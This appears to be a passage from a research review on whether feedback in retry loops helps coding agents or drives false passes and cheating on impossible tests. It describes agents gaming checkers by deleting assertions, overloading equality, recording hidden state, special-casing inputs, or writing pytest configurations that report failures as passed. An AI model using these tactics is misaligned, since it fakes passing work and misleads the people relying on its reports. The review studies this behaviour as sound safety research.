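Neither kind of search produced many correct patches. When Qi, Long and colleagues examined GenProg's reported repairs, they found correct patches for only 2 of 105 defects. Some of the tests checked only that the program exited normally, and for 37 of the 55 defects GenProg had reportedly fixed, no patch gave the right output even on the test inputs. With that error corrected, GenProg had passing patches for 18 defects, and they were wrong for 16 (89%). RSRepair had passing patches for 10 defects, and they were wrong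 for 8 (80%). With so few defects, and with RSRepair run on a smaller set, this difference is too small to show that guidance made false passes more common.

Of 110 GenProg patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to removing functionality or returning early. If the only failing test exercises a feature that other tests barely cover, removing the feature can make the failure disappear. Qi, Long and colleagues built Kali, a program that could only remove functionality, and it found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3. When they added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and ran GenProg again, it found no patches. For most of these defects, GenProg's edits probably couldn't produce a correct patch, which would make $c$ zero and every passing patch wrong.

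A larger experiment used small programs with better tests. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, collected 998 faulty versions of six assignments from an introductory programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, so one could guide the repair and the other could test the result. They ran GenProg and RSRepair, a random search then called TrpAutoRepair, 62,240 times each. GenProg found a passing patch in 25.9% of runs and RSRepair in 31.1%. The median patch from each passed 75% of the held-out tests. If the original program already passed most of its tests, the patch was more likely to break held-out behavior than to fix it.

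The students had done a similar search. They could submit as often as they liked, and each time they learned only how many tests there were and how many they had passed. Their final programs also failed some held-out tests, and the difference between the students and the repair tools was not statistically significant.

In these experiments, a weak test suite was enough to produce many false passes, with or without guidance. But GenProg could use only the number of tests passed, not error messages or failed inputs, so the results do not show what happens when a language model gets that information from a checker.

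### A repair loop with a language model

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 449 GitHub issues, in the experiment that Wu and colleagues cite. For each issue, a language model wrote a patch and a test. Patches that failed the model's own test then went through a repair loop of up to 15 rounds.

In each round, the model revised either the patch or the test. The loop kept the new pair only if it had a higher score. One third of the score depended on the test failing on the old code, one third on it passing on the new code, and one third on how many of the changed lines the test ran. The first two parts are all-or-nothing, so only the third could reward gradual improvement.

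Of Claude's 220 failed patches, 22 eventually passed, but 14 of those were false passes. This raised Claude's overall false-pass share from 21.8% to 25.5%. GPT-4o's share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

The feedback may not be the reason 14 out of 22 were false passes. The loop ran only on issues where the first patch had failed, and those are likely to be harder. In some cases the model's test was probably wrong, so a correct patch would fail it. Fresh attempts on the same issues might have produced just as many false passes, but there was no such comparison.

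The researchers did vary the information given to the model. Adding the two models together gives these results for the late passes:

| Information in the prompt | Passes | False passes | False-pass share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test and details such as the faulty line | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| The details without the test | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| Pass or fail only | 30 | 19 | 63% |

More information led to more passes, but the split between correct and false passes was almost the same with full information as with a pass/fail flag. The extra information seems to have made both kinds of pass more likely by about the same factor. With so few passes, a moderate difference in either direction is still possible.

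The flag-only loop did better than we would expect from a blind search, where a failed attempt gives no hint about where to look next. A language model can reread the issue and its own patch, so it may find a mistake even when told only that the patch failed.

### Repairs that break other things

The ten-test example assumed that repairs never broke anything, an assumption that matters more as the test suite grows. Suppose there are 100 tests and the program fails 50 of them. As before, each retry has a 1/2 chance of repairing one failure, but now it also has a 1% chance of breaking each passing test. On average it repairs half a test and breaks half a test, so the loop makes no progress. If the loop discarded every version that did not raise the score, it would pass all 100 tests after about 214 retries, compared with 100 retries if repairs broke nothing.

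The same thing happens in satisfiability, where flipping a variable to fix one clause may break others. *Walksat stalls well below the satisfiability threshold* (2016) proves that a method much like Schöning's gets stuck on large random formulas that have solutions.

Language models also break working programs. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise faulty solutions to 30 short Python exercises three times, even if an earlier revision had already fixed them. When the model saw the results of running its latest program, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision and 67.3% after two. Between those two revisions, the share of runs that had produced a correct program at least once rose from 82.0% to 84.7%.

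Gao and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. Let $q$ be the fraction of programs that are correct, $\alpha$ the chance that a revision repairs a wrong one, and $\beta$ the chance that it breaks a correct one. A round of revision changes $q$ by

$$(1-q)\alpha-q\beta,$$

which is negative once $q$ exceeds $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A threshold loop avoids this loss if its checker accepts correct programs, because it stops. If the checker rejects a correct program, the loop keeps revising it. This happened in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, where Claude's repairs turned two correct patches into wrong ones.

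The feedback also has to describe the current candidate. Gao and colleagues gave models a correct program together with a failure report from an earlier, wrong version. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model then broke the program in 34 of 135 trials, compared with 4 of 135 when the report was up to date. In one exercise, the correct program shifted each letter by 4 places, and the old report came from a version that shifted by 12. A smaller model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs.

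### Leaps

A language model can also make much larger changes in one retry than a local search would. In the leap-year example, the failed test shows only that 1900 should return False. No test rewards the rule about years divisible by 400, so a hill-climber that tried one small edit at a time wouldn't raise its score by adding it. A model that knows the Gregorian calendar may recognise the problem from the one failure and write program A immediately. GenProg couldn't do this because it only rearranged existing code.

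Such leaps can make honest retries succeed much sooner than the ten-test arithmetic predicts, because one insight may fix every failure at once. They can also help an exploit, if a failed test leads the model to realise it could edit the test file. Experiments are needed to measure how often models leap and how often they make small edits to the old attempt.

### At the bar

A threshold loop stops searching as soon as the checker accepts a program. Programs A, B and C all pass three out of three tests, so they get the same score, and the loop returns whichever it reaches first.

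Smith and colleagues give an example from GenProg. A student's function for finding the median of three numbers passed five of the six tests in one suite, but in some cases it returned nothing. GenProg found a patch that passed all six. It removed one condition and added these lines:

```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

The patched function gives 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. The original passed six of the seven held-out tests, and the patched version passed five. When run on the same program with a different random seed, GenProg instead added the missing `return n3` at the end of the function, and that version passes all seven. Both patches had a perfect score on the tests GenProg used in its search, so only the random seed determined which one it returned.

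In a local search, unlike in independent resampling, the failed attempt also affects which program the loop returns, because programs close to it are easier to reach. That closeness could favour an exploit that the model would hardly ever write on a fresh attempt, such as C. But closeness alone does not favour the exploit, because A only extends one line and so is also close to the failed program.

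## Do models use the feedback, or would a fresh attempt do as well?

More attempts raise a model's pass rate even if it learns nothing between them, so when a feedback loop solves more tasks than a single attempt, the gain may come entirely from the extra attempts. This may also be true of the legitimate gain that models in *ImpossibleBench* made from repeated submissions. To find out whether a model uses the feedback, a researcher has to compare the loop with an equal number of fresh attempts from the original prompt.

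Early work often didn't compare feedback with fresh attempts. In Reflexion (2023), a model writes itself a lesson after each failure, and in Self-Refine (2023), it criticises and revises its own output. Verma points out that both reported gains over baselines that did not iterate. Olausson and colleagues then accounted for the compute that repair uses and found that repair was often no better than drawing more independent samples. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) notes that GPT-4 benefited from repair in the Olausson experiments, while GPT-3.5 often did not. All the models in those experiments date from 2022 and 2023, so the question needed new experiments.

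### A failed program in the prompt

Verma tested three Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the 378 exercises of MBPP+. After a failed first attempt, each model had up to eight retries, all of the same kind. The table shows the percentage of exercises solved.

| Model | First attempt only | Fresh draws | Old program and notice | Old program and test output | Same, with an explanation first |
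|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Retrying with test output raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over a single attempt, while fresh attempts raised it by 18.3. Fresh attempts also did better at 3B, but at 7B the differences were too small to show which method was better.

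Models shown their failed program with a notice that carried no information scored lower than fresh attempts, by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 at 3B. Replacing the notice with real test output added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The test output quoted inputs from the same suite that decided success, so any leak should have favoured feedback. Asking the model to explain the failure before retrying helped a little at 3B and 7B, but it used 2.5 times as many output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) as fresh attempts at 7B, and 5.5 times as many at 1.5B.

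Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, meaning that seeing the failed program keeps the next attempt close to it. When the prompt included the old program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% for fresh draws. Local search relies partly on small changes, but a near-copy of a failing program will usually fail the same test.

Verma also tested whether a longer prompt could itself have confused such small models. Adding two solved examples from other exercises to the prompt had no measurable effect. The penalty appeared in a second model family too, DeepSeek-Coder, where the notice condition scored 13.8 points below fresh draws at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 points below at 6.7 billion.

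Across six model configurations, the penalty shrank as the quality of the first attempt improved (a correlation of 0.96). Verma attributes this to better first attempts doing less harm as anchors. But part of the trend arises because weaker models fail more exercises and so have more retries on which the methods can differ. As a share of the exercises each model failed at first, the penalty still shrank, but mainly for the two strongest models. It was 14–18% for the four weakest configurations, 11% for the larger DeepSeek model and 7% for Qwen 7B.

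### Where failed inputs helped

İşcan came to a different conclusion about the information in feedback. The experiment used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 hard cases, each an exercise that the model had failed in eight earlier draws. Every condition had four attempts per case. Some prompts listed up to six failed inputs from a visible test suite, with the expected outputs. An attempt counted as a success only if it also passed a hidden suite.

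| Added to the task | Cases with a program that passed the visible tests | Cases with a program that passed both suites |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh draws) | 42 | 26 |
| Failed inputs | 23 | 15 |
| Old program and notice | 13 | 8 |
| Old program, notice and generic bullet points | 15 | 11 |
| Old program, notice and failed inputs | 35 | 26 |

When the prompt included the old program, adding the failed inputs raised the number of successes from 8 to 26. A placebo of generic bullet points in the same place led to only 11. İşcan preregistered these comparisons, and both were statistically significant.

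Feedback still did no better than fresh draws, which also solved 26 cases. The two methods solved only 6 of the same cases, so each solved 20 that the other missed. A second set of four fresh draws would also have solved some new cases, so the small overlap is not by itself a reason to run both methods.

Including the old program in the prompt seems to have caused most of the drop in solved cases. The prompt also told the model that its solution had failed and asked for a corrected, different one. When İşcan kept this notice but left out the old program, the models solved 23 cases, close to the 26 for fresh draws. The program also made the prompt much longer, but Verma's test with solved examples suggests that length alone did not cause the drop.

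In both experiments, small models did worse when shown only a failed program, and full feedback did not beat fresh draws. The experiments disagree on whether failed inputs are more useful than a notice, and several differences in design could explain why. Verma retried every exercise that a model had failed once, and many of those can be solved by another draw without any information about the failure. İşcan kept only cases that were still unsolved after eight draws, where the model is more likely to need help. İşcan's prompts also listed several failures and showed the best program so far, while Verma's showed the failed program with its failing input. The hidden suite can't explain the disagreement, because it made success harder for a model that only fitted the failed inputs.

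The two studies' results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. Verma's gain of 2.6 points at 3B is about 10 of the 152 exercises that the model had failed at first, or 7%. İşcan's gain over the old program and notice is 18 of 290 cases, or 6%. Test output did no worse than the notice in any of Verma's six configurations, so a small real effect is plausible there too. But İşcan's effect did not replicate in a separate sample of 60 cases. Generic bullet points led to a solution in three cases where the failed inputs did not, and the reverse happened in one.

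If feedback supports local search, it should work best when the current program is already partly right. İşcan's initial data showed this pattern, but follow-up runs did not support it. Initially, feedback solved 10 more cases than fresh draws among the 109 where the best earlier program passed at least a third of the visible tests, and 8 fewer among the 159 where it passed none. İşcan made this split after seeing the results. In the follow-up runs, which used the more promising cases, providing the old program and a record of its execution did no better than providing placebos without content.

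### Repair and damage

In a threshold loop with a reliable checker, every retry starts from a wrong program, so feedback beats a fresh attempt only if the model is more likely to repair that program than to write a correct one from scratch. If the loop also revises correct programs, then by the formula from Gao and colleagues, another revision helps only while the fraction $q$ of correct programs is below $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program and $\beta$ is the chance that it breaks a correct one.

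*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) derives an equivalent limit for a system that flags suspicious answers and replaces each with a retry. In that system, $q$ is the fraction of flagged answers that were correct. The measured rates give very different values for the limit.

| Model and retry | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers damaged | Retry helps if the correct share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
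| Qwen2.5 7B, code, current test results | 113 of 135 | 5 of 135 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, code, current test results | 120 of 135 | 4 of 135 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, code, neutral filler text | 119 of 135 | 17 of 135 | 88% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, school mathematics | 58 of 473 | 50 of 67 | 14% |

The last row comes from Hegde's experiment with an old, weak model. The detector was right about 88% of the answers it flagged, but 540 retries gained only 8 correct answers. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained about 66.

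For the coding rows, Gao and colleagues ran five trials from one wrong and one correct program for each of 27 exercises. They chose exercises for which an earlier run had found a correct program, so the repair rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The prompt showed the current program and allowed the model to return it unchanged. Anchoring on an old answer can keep the model from losing a correct one, though it hurts when the answer is wrong. Hegde's retry was closer to a new attempt at the whole problem, with worked examples chosen to suit the suspected error, so there was little to stop the model from replacing a correct first answer.

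The high repair rates do not show that the coding models used the test results. When told that no results were available, the 14B model repaired 126 of 135 wrong programs, slightly more than with the results. Current results may have helped more with leaving correct programs alone, since the model damaged 4 with them and 17 with filler text. Gao and colleagues did not include fresh attempts, so their repair rates do not show whether feedback was better than starting again.

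### Larger models

Feedback does relatively better in comparisons on larger models. Arimbur gave four models five attempts at each of the 164 HumanEval exercises. Fresh draws scored higher than repair for Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% to 76.8%). Repair scored higher for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% to 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% to 86.0%). The methods tied at 92.7% for Qwen3 32B.

The repair loop always picked the most probable next word, while the fresh draws used a temperature of 0.8, so the two methods differed in more than feedback. The results also varied between sessions. After two repairs with the same kind of prompt, the 70B model had solved 90.9% of the exercises in one session and 87.8% in another, a larger gap than repair's advantage over fresh draws.

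Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, tested a richer form of feedback, execution traces, which record the values of variables as the program runs. They first point out that a failure alone provides little information. If one of 1,000 equally likely edits is correct, identifying it takes about 10 bits of information. Trying one wrong edit leaves 999 possibilities, so it provides only 0.0014 bits. A trace contains at least as much information about the fault as the final output does, but the model may be unable to use it.

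One experiment compared up to six attempts with traces against six fresh attempts, on tasks where an ordinary repair loop had already failed six times. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, the advantage of traces grew with model size.

| Qwen2.5 model | Tasks left by the repair loop | Solved by fresh draws | Solved with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 320 | 84 (26%) | 93 (29%) |
| 14B | 258 | 64 (25%) | 85 (33%) |
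| 32B | 222 | 45 (20%) | 63 (28%) |
| 72B | 214 | 34 (16%) | 58 (27%) |

Ordinary repair had already failed on these tasks, so the selection favours fresh draws over another round of the same feedback. Six fresh draws solved over a fifth of them, which shows that persisting with a bad start can leave solvable tasks unsolved. The original loop was often stuck, and 28% of its retries returned exactly the same code. Traces reduced that to 8%.

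Breaking the anchor did not always make traces more useful than a fresh attempt. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the models solved 22 of 449 leftover tasks with traces and 29 with fresh draws, a difference that could be chance. Traces did not help even on the tests whose inputs the models could see. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that these programs more often used the wrong algorithm, so the traces accurately recorded a mistaken approach.

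Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, retried 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 model, to fix real bugs in Python projects. In each attempt, the model had a short session to edit files and run tests. A plain retry fixed 29.8% of the failures, and a retry with the transcript of the failed session fixed 39.2%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 18.9 points, so the difference may be due to chance. An early analysis of the first 46 bugs found a significant gain of 18.6 points, but the remaining 29 bugs showed no gain. For the larger GPT-5.4, the transcript added 10.6 points, with an even wider interval.

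Ye and colleagues also tested a notice without the transcript. GPT-5.4 mini fixed 43% of failures with the transcript and 31% with the notice, a significant difference. GPT-5.4 fixed 58% and 41%, but with only 85 failures the difference was not significant. The transcript may have helped partly by prompting the model to act. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 mini edited no source files in 31% of plain retries, compared with 14% of retries with the transcript.

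In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest advantage for feedback. They gave three models five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. A task counts as solved if any attempt passed.

| Model | Fresh draws | Retries with a summary and the test outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
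| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 74.1% | 77.6% |

The same model analysed each attempt and wrote the summary for the next one, so the feedback loop used extra computation beyond its five attempts. The experiment also didn't test a content-free notice, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the test outcome and how much from the analysis. But all three models improved with feedback, and they are much stronger than the ones Verma and İşcan tested.

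Without tests, the order reversed, with fresh attempts averaging 72.3% and successive revisions 69.3%. Part of this gap may arise because the model could pick the best of five fresh attempts but had to submit its last revision. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found independent attempts better on competition mathematics, including for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It combined the independent answers by majority vote, so again a mistake in one attempt didn't have to decide the result.

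Strong models still repeat failed strategies, some much more often than others. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) measured how often command-line agents repeated a failed strategy, or a superficial variant of it, when a task contained something unexpected. GPT-5.5 did so in 9.8% of runs, GPT-5.4 mini in 15.2% and Grok-4.20 in 40.7%. After repeating once, GPT-5.4 mini did so again half the time, compared with 9% of the time for GPT-5.5. These rates do not measure how much the repetition hurt performance, but they suggest that anchoring depends on the model as well as on the loop.

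### False passes and the ability to use feedback

To improve its result using a checker's feedback, a model has to turn a message about a failure into a change that removes the failure, whether that change is an exploit or an honest repair. If a model does no better with feedback than when it is told only that it failed or makes a fresh attempt, testing it is unlikely to show how feedback would affect false passes in a stronger model.

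In İşcan's results, fresh draws produced a program that passed the visible tests in 42 cases, and in 16 of those (38%) no program also passed the hidden tests. When the models were given the old program and the inputs it failed, this happened in 9 of 35 cases (26%). False passes were no more common with feedback, and the difference could be due to chance. But the models barely used the feedback to write a special case for each listed input. Only 4.0% of programs written with feedback passed the visible tests, compared with 3.9% of fresh draws.

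Ye and colleagues saw a different pattern with GPT-5.4 mini. They ran each project's full test suite on the retries that had passed the tests for the bug.

| Added to the retry prompt | Passing retries | Retries that failed other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 3 (6%) |
| Lesson written by the model | 67 | 3 (4%) |
| Extract from the test output | 64 | 9 (14%) |
| Transcript, with final test output | 71 | 11 (15%) |
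| Lesson and extract | 72 | 16 (22%) |

Retries that had seen test output from the failed attempt more often failed tests that the developers' own fix passes. If we count only retries that passed the full suite, the transcript's advantage over a plain retry falls from 9.4 points to 5.0, while the lesson's advantage stays at 7.2. Ye and colleagues suggest that details of the failed tests may lead the model to write patches aimed at those tests.

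They added this check after seeing the main results, and the counts are small. Some of the other tests measured only formatting or timing, and the pattern weakened when those tests were excluded. The informed retries also produced passing fixes for more of the bugs. If those additional bugs were harder, they could have led to more false passes under any method.

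## Do coding agents cheat more after being told why they failed?

The test results alone don't show whether GPT-5.4 mini's fixes that broke other tests were shortcuts aimed at the tests or ordinary mistakes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using impossible tasks and counting every pass as cheating, regardless of intent.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

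Zhong and colleagues had a language model alter the tests for 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified. Their *one-off* version changes a single expected value. In one LiveCodeBench problem, the task is to count the integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, only 12 and 18 qualify, so the answer is 2.

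```python
assert candidate(10, 20, 3) == 2   # original test
assert candidate(10, 20, 3) == 3   # altered test
```

The *conflicting* version keeps the correct test and adds another that expects a different result for the same input. For the GitHub issues, the researchers discarded any altered test that the reference fix or the unchanged code could still pass. The prompts told the agent not to edit the tests and to stop if it found a flawed one.

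The transcripts contained four kinds of cheating, and the table shows how each would work on the leap-year function. The test suite requires `is_leap(1900)` to equal both `True` and `False` in the first three rows, and only `True` in the last row.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Editing the tests | Delete one of the two assertions |
| Overloading comparison | Return an object that Python treats as equal to both values |
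| Recording extra state | Count the calls, and change the answer on the second one |
| Special-casing | Add `if year == 1900: return True` |

On the conflicting GitHub tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs. In one case, o3 wrote code in which comparing two database fields with `<` set a hidden flag that changed the result of the next `==`.

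### One submission or ten

By default, an agent could submit up to ten times, and after each failure it saw which tests had failed. Zhong and colleagues compared this with allowing only one submission. On average across the models, allowing repeated submissions raised the pass rate on the original GitHub tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after legitimate attempts have failed.

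The comparison changes both the number of submissions and the information agents receive, so it can't show which of them mattered. The extra submissions alone could easily explain the rise in cheating from 33% to 38%. If every agent that hadn't cheated used nine more submissions, a less than 1% chance of cheating on each would produce the whole rise.

Agents with only one submission could also get feedback. They had a shell, and the example prompt for these tasks includes the test command, so they could run the tests as often as they liked before submitting. The experiment therefore measures the effect of extra official verdicts. The effect of having any feedback at all could be larger.

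The results also don't show how feedback changes the false-pass share. On impossible tasks, the share is 100% with or without feedback. On the original tasks, most passes are presumably honest, but the researchers found some cheating there. Feedback could increase cheating on impossible tasks and still lower the false-pass share on ordinary ones, if it helps honest repairs more than it helps cheating.

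### Three explanations

Cheating could rise over repeated submissions simply because the agent has more chances to cheat. Feedback could also give the agent information about the checker, such as the value a test expects. Or failure could make the agent more prone to use an exploit that it could have used earlier.

An experiment could test these explanations by allowing the same number of attempts in every condition. If only the number of attempts matters, fresh attempts from the original prompt should produce as much cheating as retries with feedback. If the information in the feedback matters, showing the failed tests should produce more cheating than a bare notice of failure. If failing makes the model more inclined to cheat, the bare notice should produce more cheating than fresh attempts.

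On an impossible task, however, even a failure notice with no details gives the model information. A model with high confidence in its program can infer from the rejection that the checker is wrong. To fully separate the model's disposition to cheat from the effect of this information, researchers have to change the model's internals and keep the prompt the same.

### How much do extra chances explain?

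An experiment that predates *ImpossibleBench* suggests that extra chances alone are not always enough to make a model cheat. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) asked models to review a checklist for an expensive training run. Some items were unfinished, and a model could earn a high reward only by making the list look complete. After a low reward, they showed the model its score and asked it to reflect on how to do better.

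GPT-4o mini gamed the task in 2% of these runs, but in none of 10,240 single attempts. Even if its true rate per attempt were 0.03%, about the highest plausible given that result, ten independent attempts would game the task only 0.3% of the time. With reflection, other models gamed the task at rates as high as 97%, compared with about 1% or less in single attempts. But the reflection prompt explicitly asked for a better score, so the experiment can't separate the effect of failure from the effect of that request.

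*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating over later rounds in newer models. The researchers first trained small models that learned to cheat pytest, a Python testing tool. One of them usually wrote a configuration file that made pytest report failed tests as passed. The researchers then showed its passing programs to other models without this training, as examples of a teammate's successful work on other problems.

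Each of these other models attempted 163 hard programming problems. If a model's first program failed, the model saw pytest's output and could revise the program for up to eight rounds. Three models that rarely cheated on the first attempt cheated more often in later rounds.

| Model | Examples shown | Cheated on first attempt | Eight independent attempts at that rate | Cheated in feedback rounds |
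|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 0.4% | 3.2% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 1.8% | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 3.8% | 26.7% | 19.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 3 | 0.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 10 | 0.4% | 3.2% | 4.4% |

The fourth column is calculated as $1-(1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the cheating rate on the first attempt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, having more attempts is enough to explain the rise. GPT-5.5 cheated at two to eight times the calculated rate, so something else probably contributed.

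The excess may not be due to feedback. The last column covers only problems on which the first attempt failed, and these are harder than average, so the selection effect across tasks could account for some of it. GPT-5.5's rates also varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of nine to ten percentage points.

The different denominators can reverse the comparison. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 84.9% of first attempts but only 17.9% of the problems that reached the feedback rounds. A successful cheat on the first attempt ended the run, so most of the problems it cheated on never reached those rounds.

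In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks, perhaps because an agent needs less time to understand the code before it can cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on tasks that can be solved honestly. It found that nearly every coding model it tested tried to hack the checker, but rarely on easy problems, and that more models tended to try it on harder ones. This would add to the selection effect, because hard problems are the ones that reach the later rounds.

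### What does the agent need to know about the checker?

Hu and colleagues also ran feedback loops without examples of cheating. Thirteen models worked from plans by an ordinary model and revised their programs after seeing pytest's output. None cheated on more than 1% of the problems. Failure messages alone almost never led to these exploits, so the models in the main experiment probably got the idea from the examples.

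This result covers only three ways of defeating pytest, one of which uses the configuration file. The researchers did not count programs that hard-code the expected answers, even though these should be much easier to write when a failure message shows the answers. The experiment therefore can't rule out that feedback encourages hard-coding.

One sentence about the checker can greatly change how often agents cheat, even before any attempt has failed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents running GPT-5.6 Luna one-off *ImpossibleBench* problems with visible tests. The instructions forbade special-casing. When they also said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did, but those agents worked in teams, while the others worked alone.

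The sentence adds a fact about the checker, but agents may also take it as permission to cheat. Vaid favours this explanation, partly because agents often justified copying a cheat by writing that the system had accepted it before. To test how the record of acceptance affected copying, Vaid showed agents the same cheating program from a teammate and changed only that record. Agents copied the program 96% of the time when the record showed it as accepted, but 68% of the time when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

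Still, 68% copied it, which suggests that the program also gave them a method. In a separate test with no teammate and no label, showing agents a working cheat raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

A rejected exploit may therefore still influence an agent if the program stays in the prompt. Vaid had an AI reviewer judge submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw such a program, nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 cheated. The same could happen in a retry loop where an attempt passes the tests but a separate reviewer rejects it. If only the tests decide, the failed program is a less useful example of how to cheat, since it did not pass.

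Another of Vaid's experiments is closer to an ordinary retry prompt. After seeing six honest programs that had all failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The agents may have learned that honest code could not pass, or the repeated failures may have changed their disposition. The experiment can't separate these effects, but it shows that seeing honest work fail can increase cheating even when agents see no example of a cheat.

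Models may also need time to discover an exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played series of text games with a record of earlier games in the prompt. They often won and lost several games before first using a hack, then almost always used it again. Since the early games included wins, discovery seems to explain the hacking better than a reaction to failure alone.

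### Cheating before the first failure

If failure makes models more likely to cheat, cheating should become more common as failures accumulate. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) looked for this pattern in runs by three Claude 5.5 models on one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The agents could read the tests, run them in a shell and submit up to three times. With the baseline prompt, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 90, and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 60. In every case, the model cheated by making the program fit the altered test.

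There were 55 cheats, including those in runs with a warning about monitoring. In 16 of them, the agent wrote the special case into its first program, before running any test. The other 39 came after one or more test runs, all of which had failed. Half of the cheats had happened by the fourth turn.

Ghosh then compared the number of consecutive failed test runs before each cheat with the number in the 305 runs without cheating. He used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen cheating run has a longer streak of failures than a randomly chosen run without cheating, counting ties as half. The AUROC was 0.517 (95% interval 0.407 to 0.621), where 0.5 means the streak has no predictive value and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

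A second set of Sonnet runs gave 0.634, with an interval from 0.455 to 0.779. When Ghosh compared runs at the same turn, the values fell to 0.439 and 0.446. Neither set gives clear evidence that a longer streak leads to cheating, though the second set's interval is wide enough that a moderate effect is still possible.

These results are evidence against the idea that agents start out honest and turn to cheating after repeated failures. But the tests were visible from the start, so before writing any code, an agent could see both the contradiction and the number it had to return. A failed test run therefore added little information. If the tests had been hidden, an agent could not have special-cased the altered value without first getting some information about it.

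Ghosh's analysis is also exploratory. Ghosh preregistered the other experiments in the paper but decided to study streaks later, and wrote down the method before computing the results. Each task was a single function with a limit of 30 turns, and an effect that builds up over many failures might appear only in longer runs.

### Does failure change the model's disposition?

The best evidence for a change in disposition comes from measurements inside a model. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied a signal they call "task badness". They had models write short stories about everyday work, such as tuning a piano or merging code. The task went well in some stories and badly in others, and none of them involved cheating.

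As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for the stories that went badly and subtracted the average for those that went well. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the signal's strength is how far the model's current activations lie along that direction.

To check that the signal responds to failure, the researchers showed the models a failed test and a sentence stating how many times the fix had failed. The signal rose with the number of failures and levelled off at about ten. Changing the duration of the test run, another number in the prompt, had no comparable effect.

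They then examined transcripts of Qwen3.6-27B on impossible GitHub tasks. The signal rose over the ten turns before a cheat and began to separate cheating runs from honest ones about five turns before it. This rise distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. But at some point, 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which others cheated.

After Qwen edited the tests, the signal fell almost to its level on solvable tasks, but it stayed high to the end of runs in which Qwen kept failing without cheating.

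These observations alone can't show that the signal causes cheating. A model that is already going to cheat might, for example, describe its task more gloomily. So the researchers changed the activations directly while Qwen worked, a method called steering. On one impossible task, subtracting a moderate amount of the signal reduced cheating from 97% of runs to 39%. On another task, adding the same amount raised it from 41% to 87%.

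With the moderate reduction, Qwen still recognised that no program could pass the tests. In the runs where it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the submission limit. When the researchers added the signal, Qwen recognised the contradiction just as often but gave up on honest fixes sooner. The signal seems to affect how long the model keeps trying honest fixes before it cheats.

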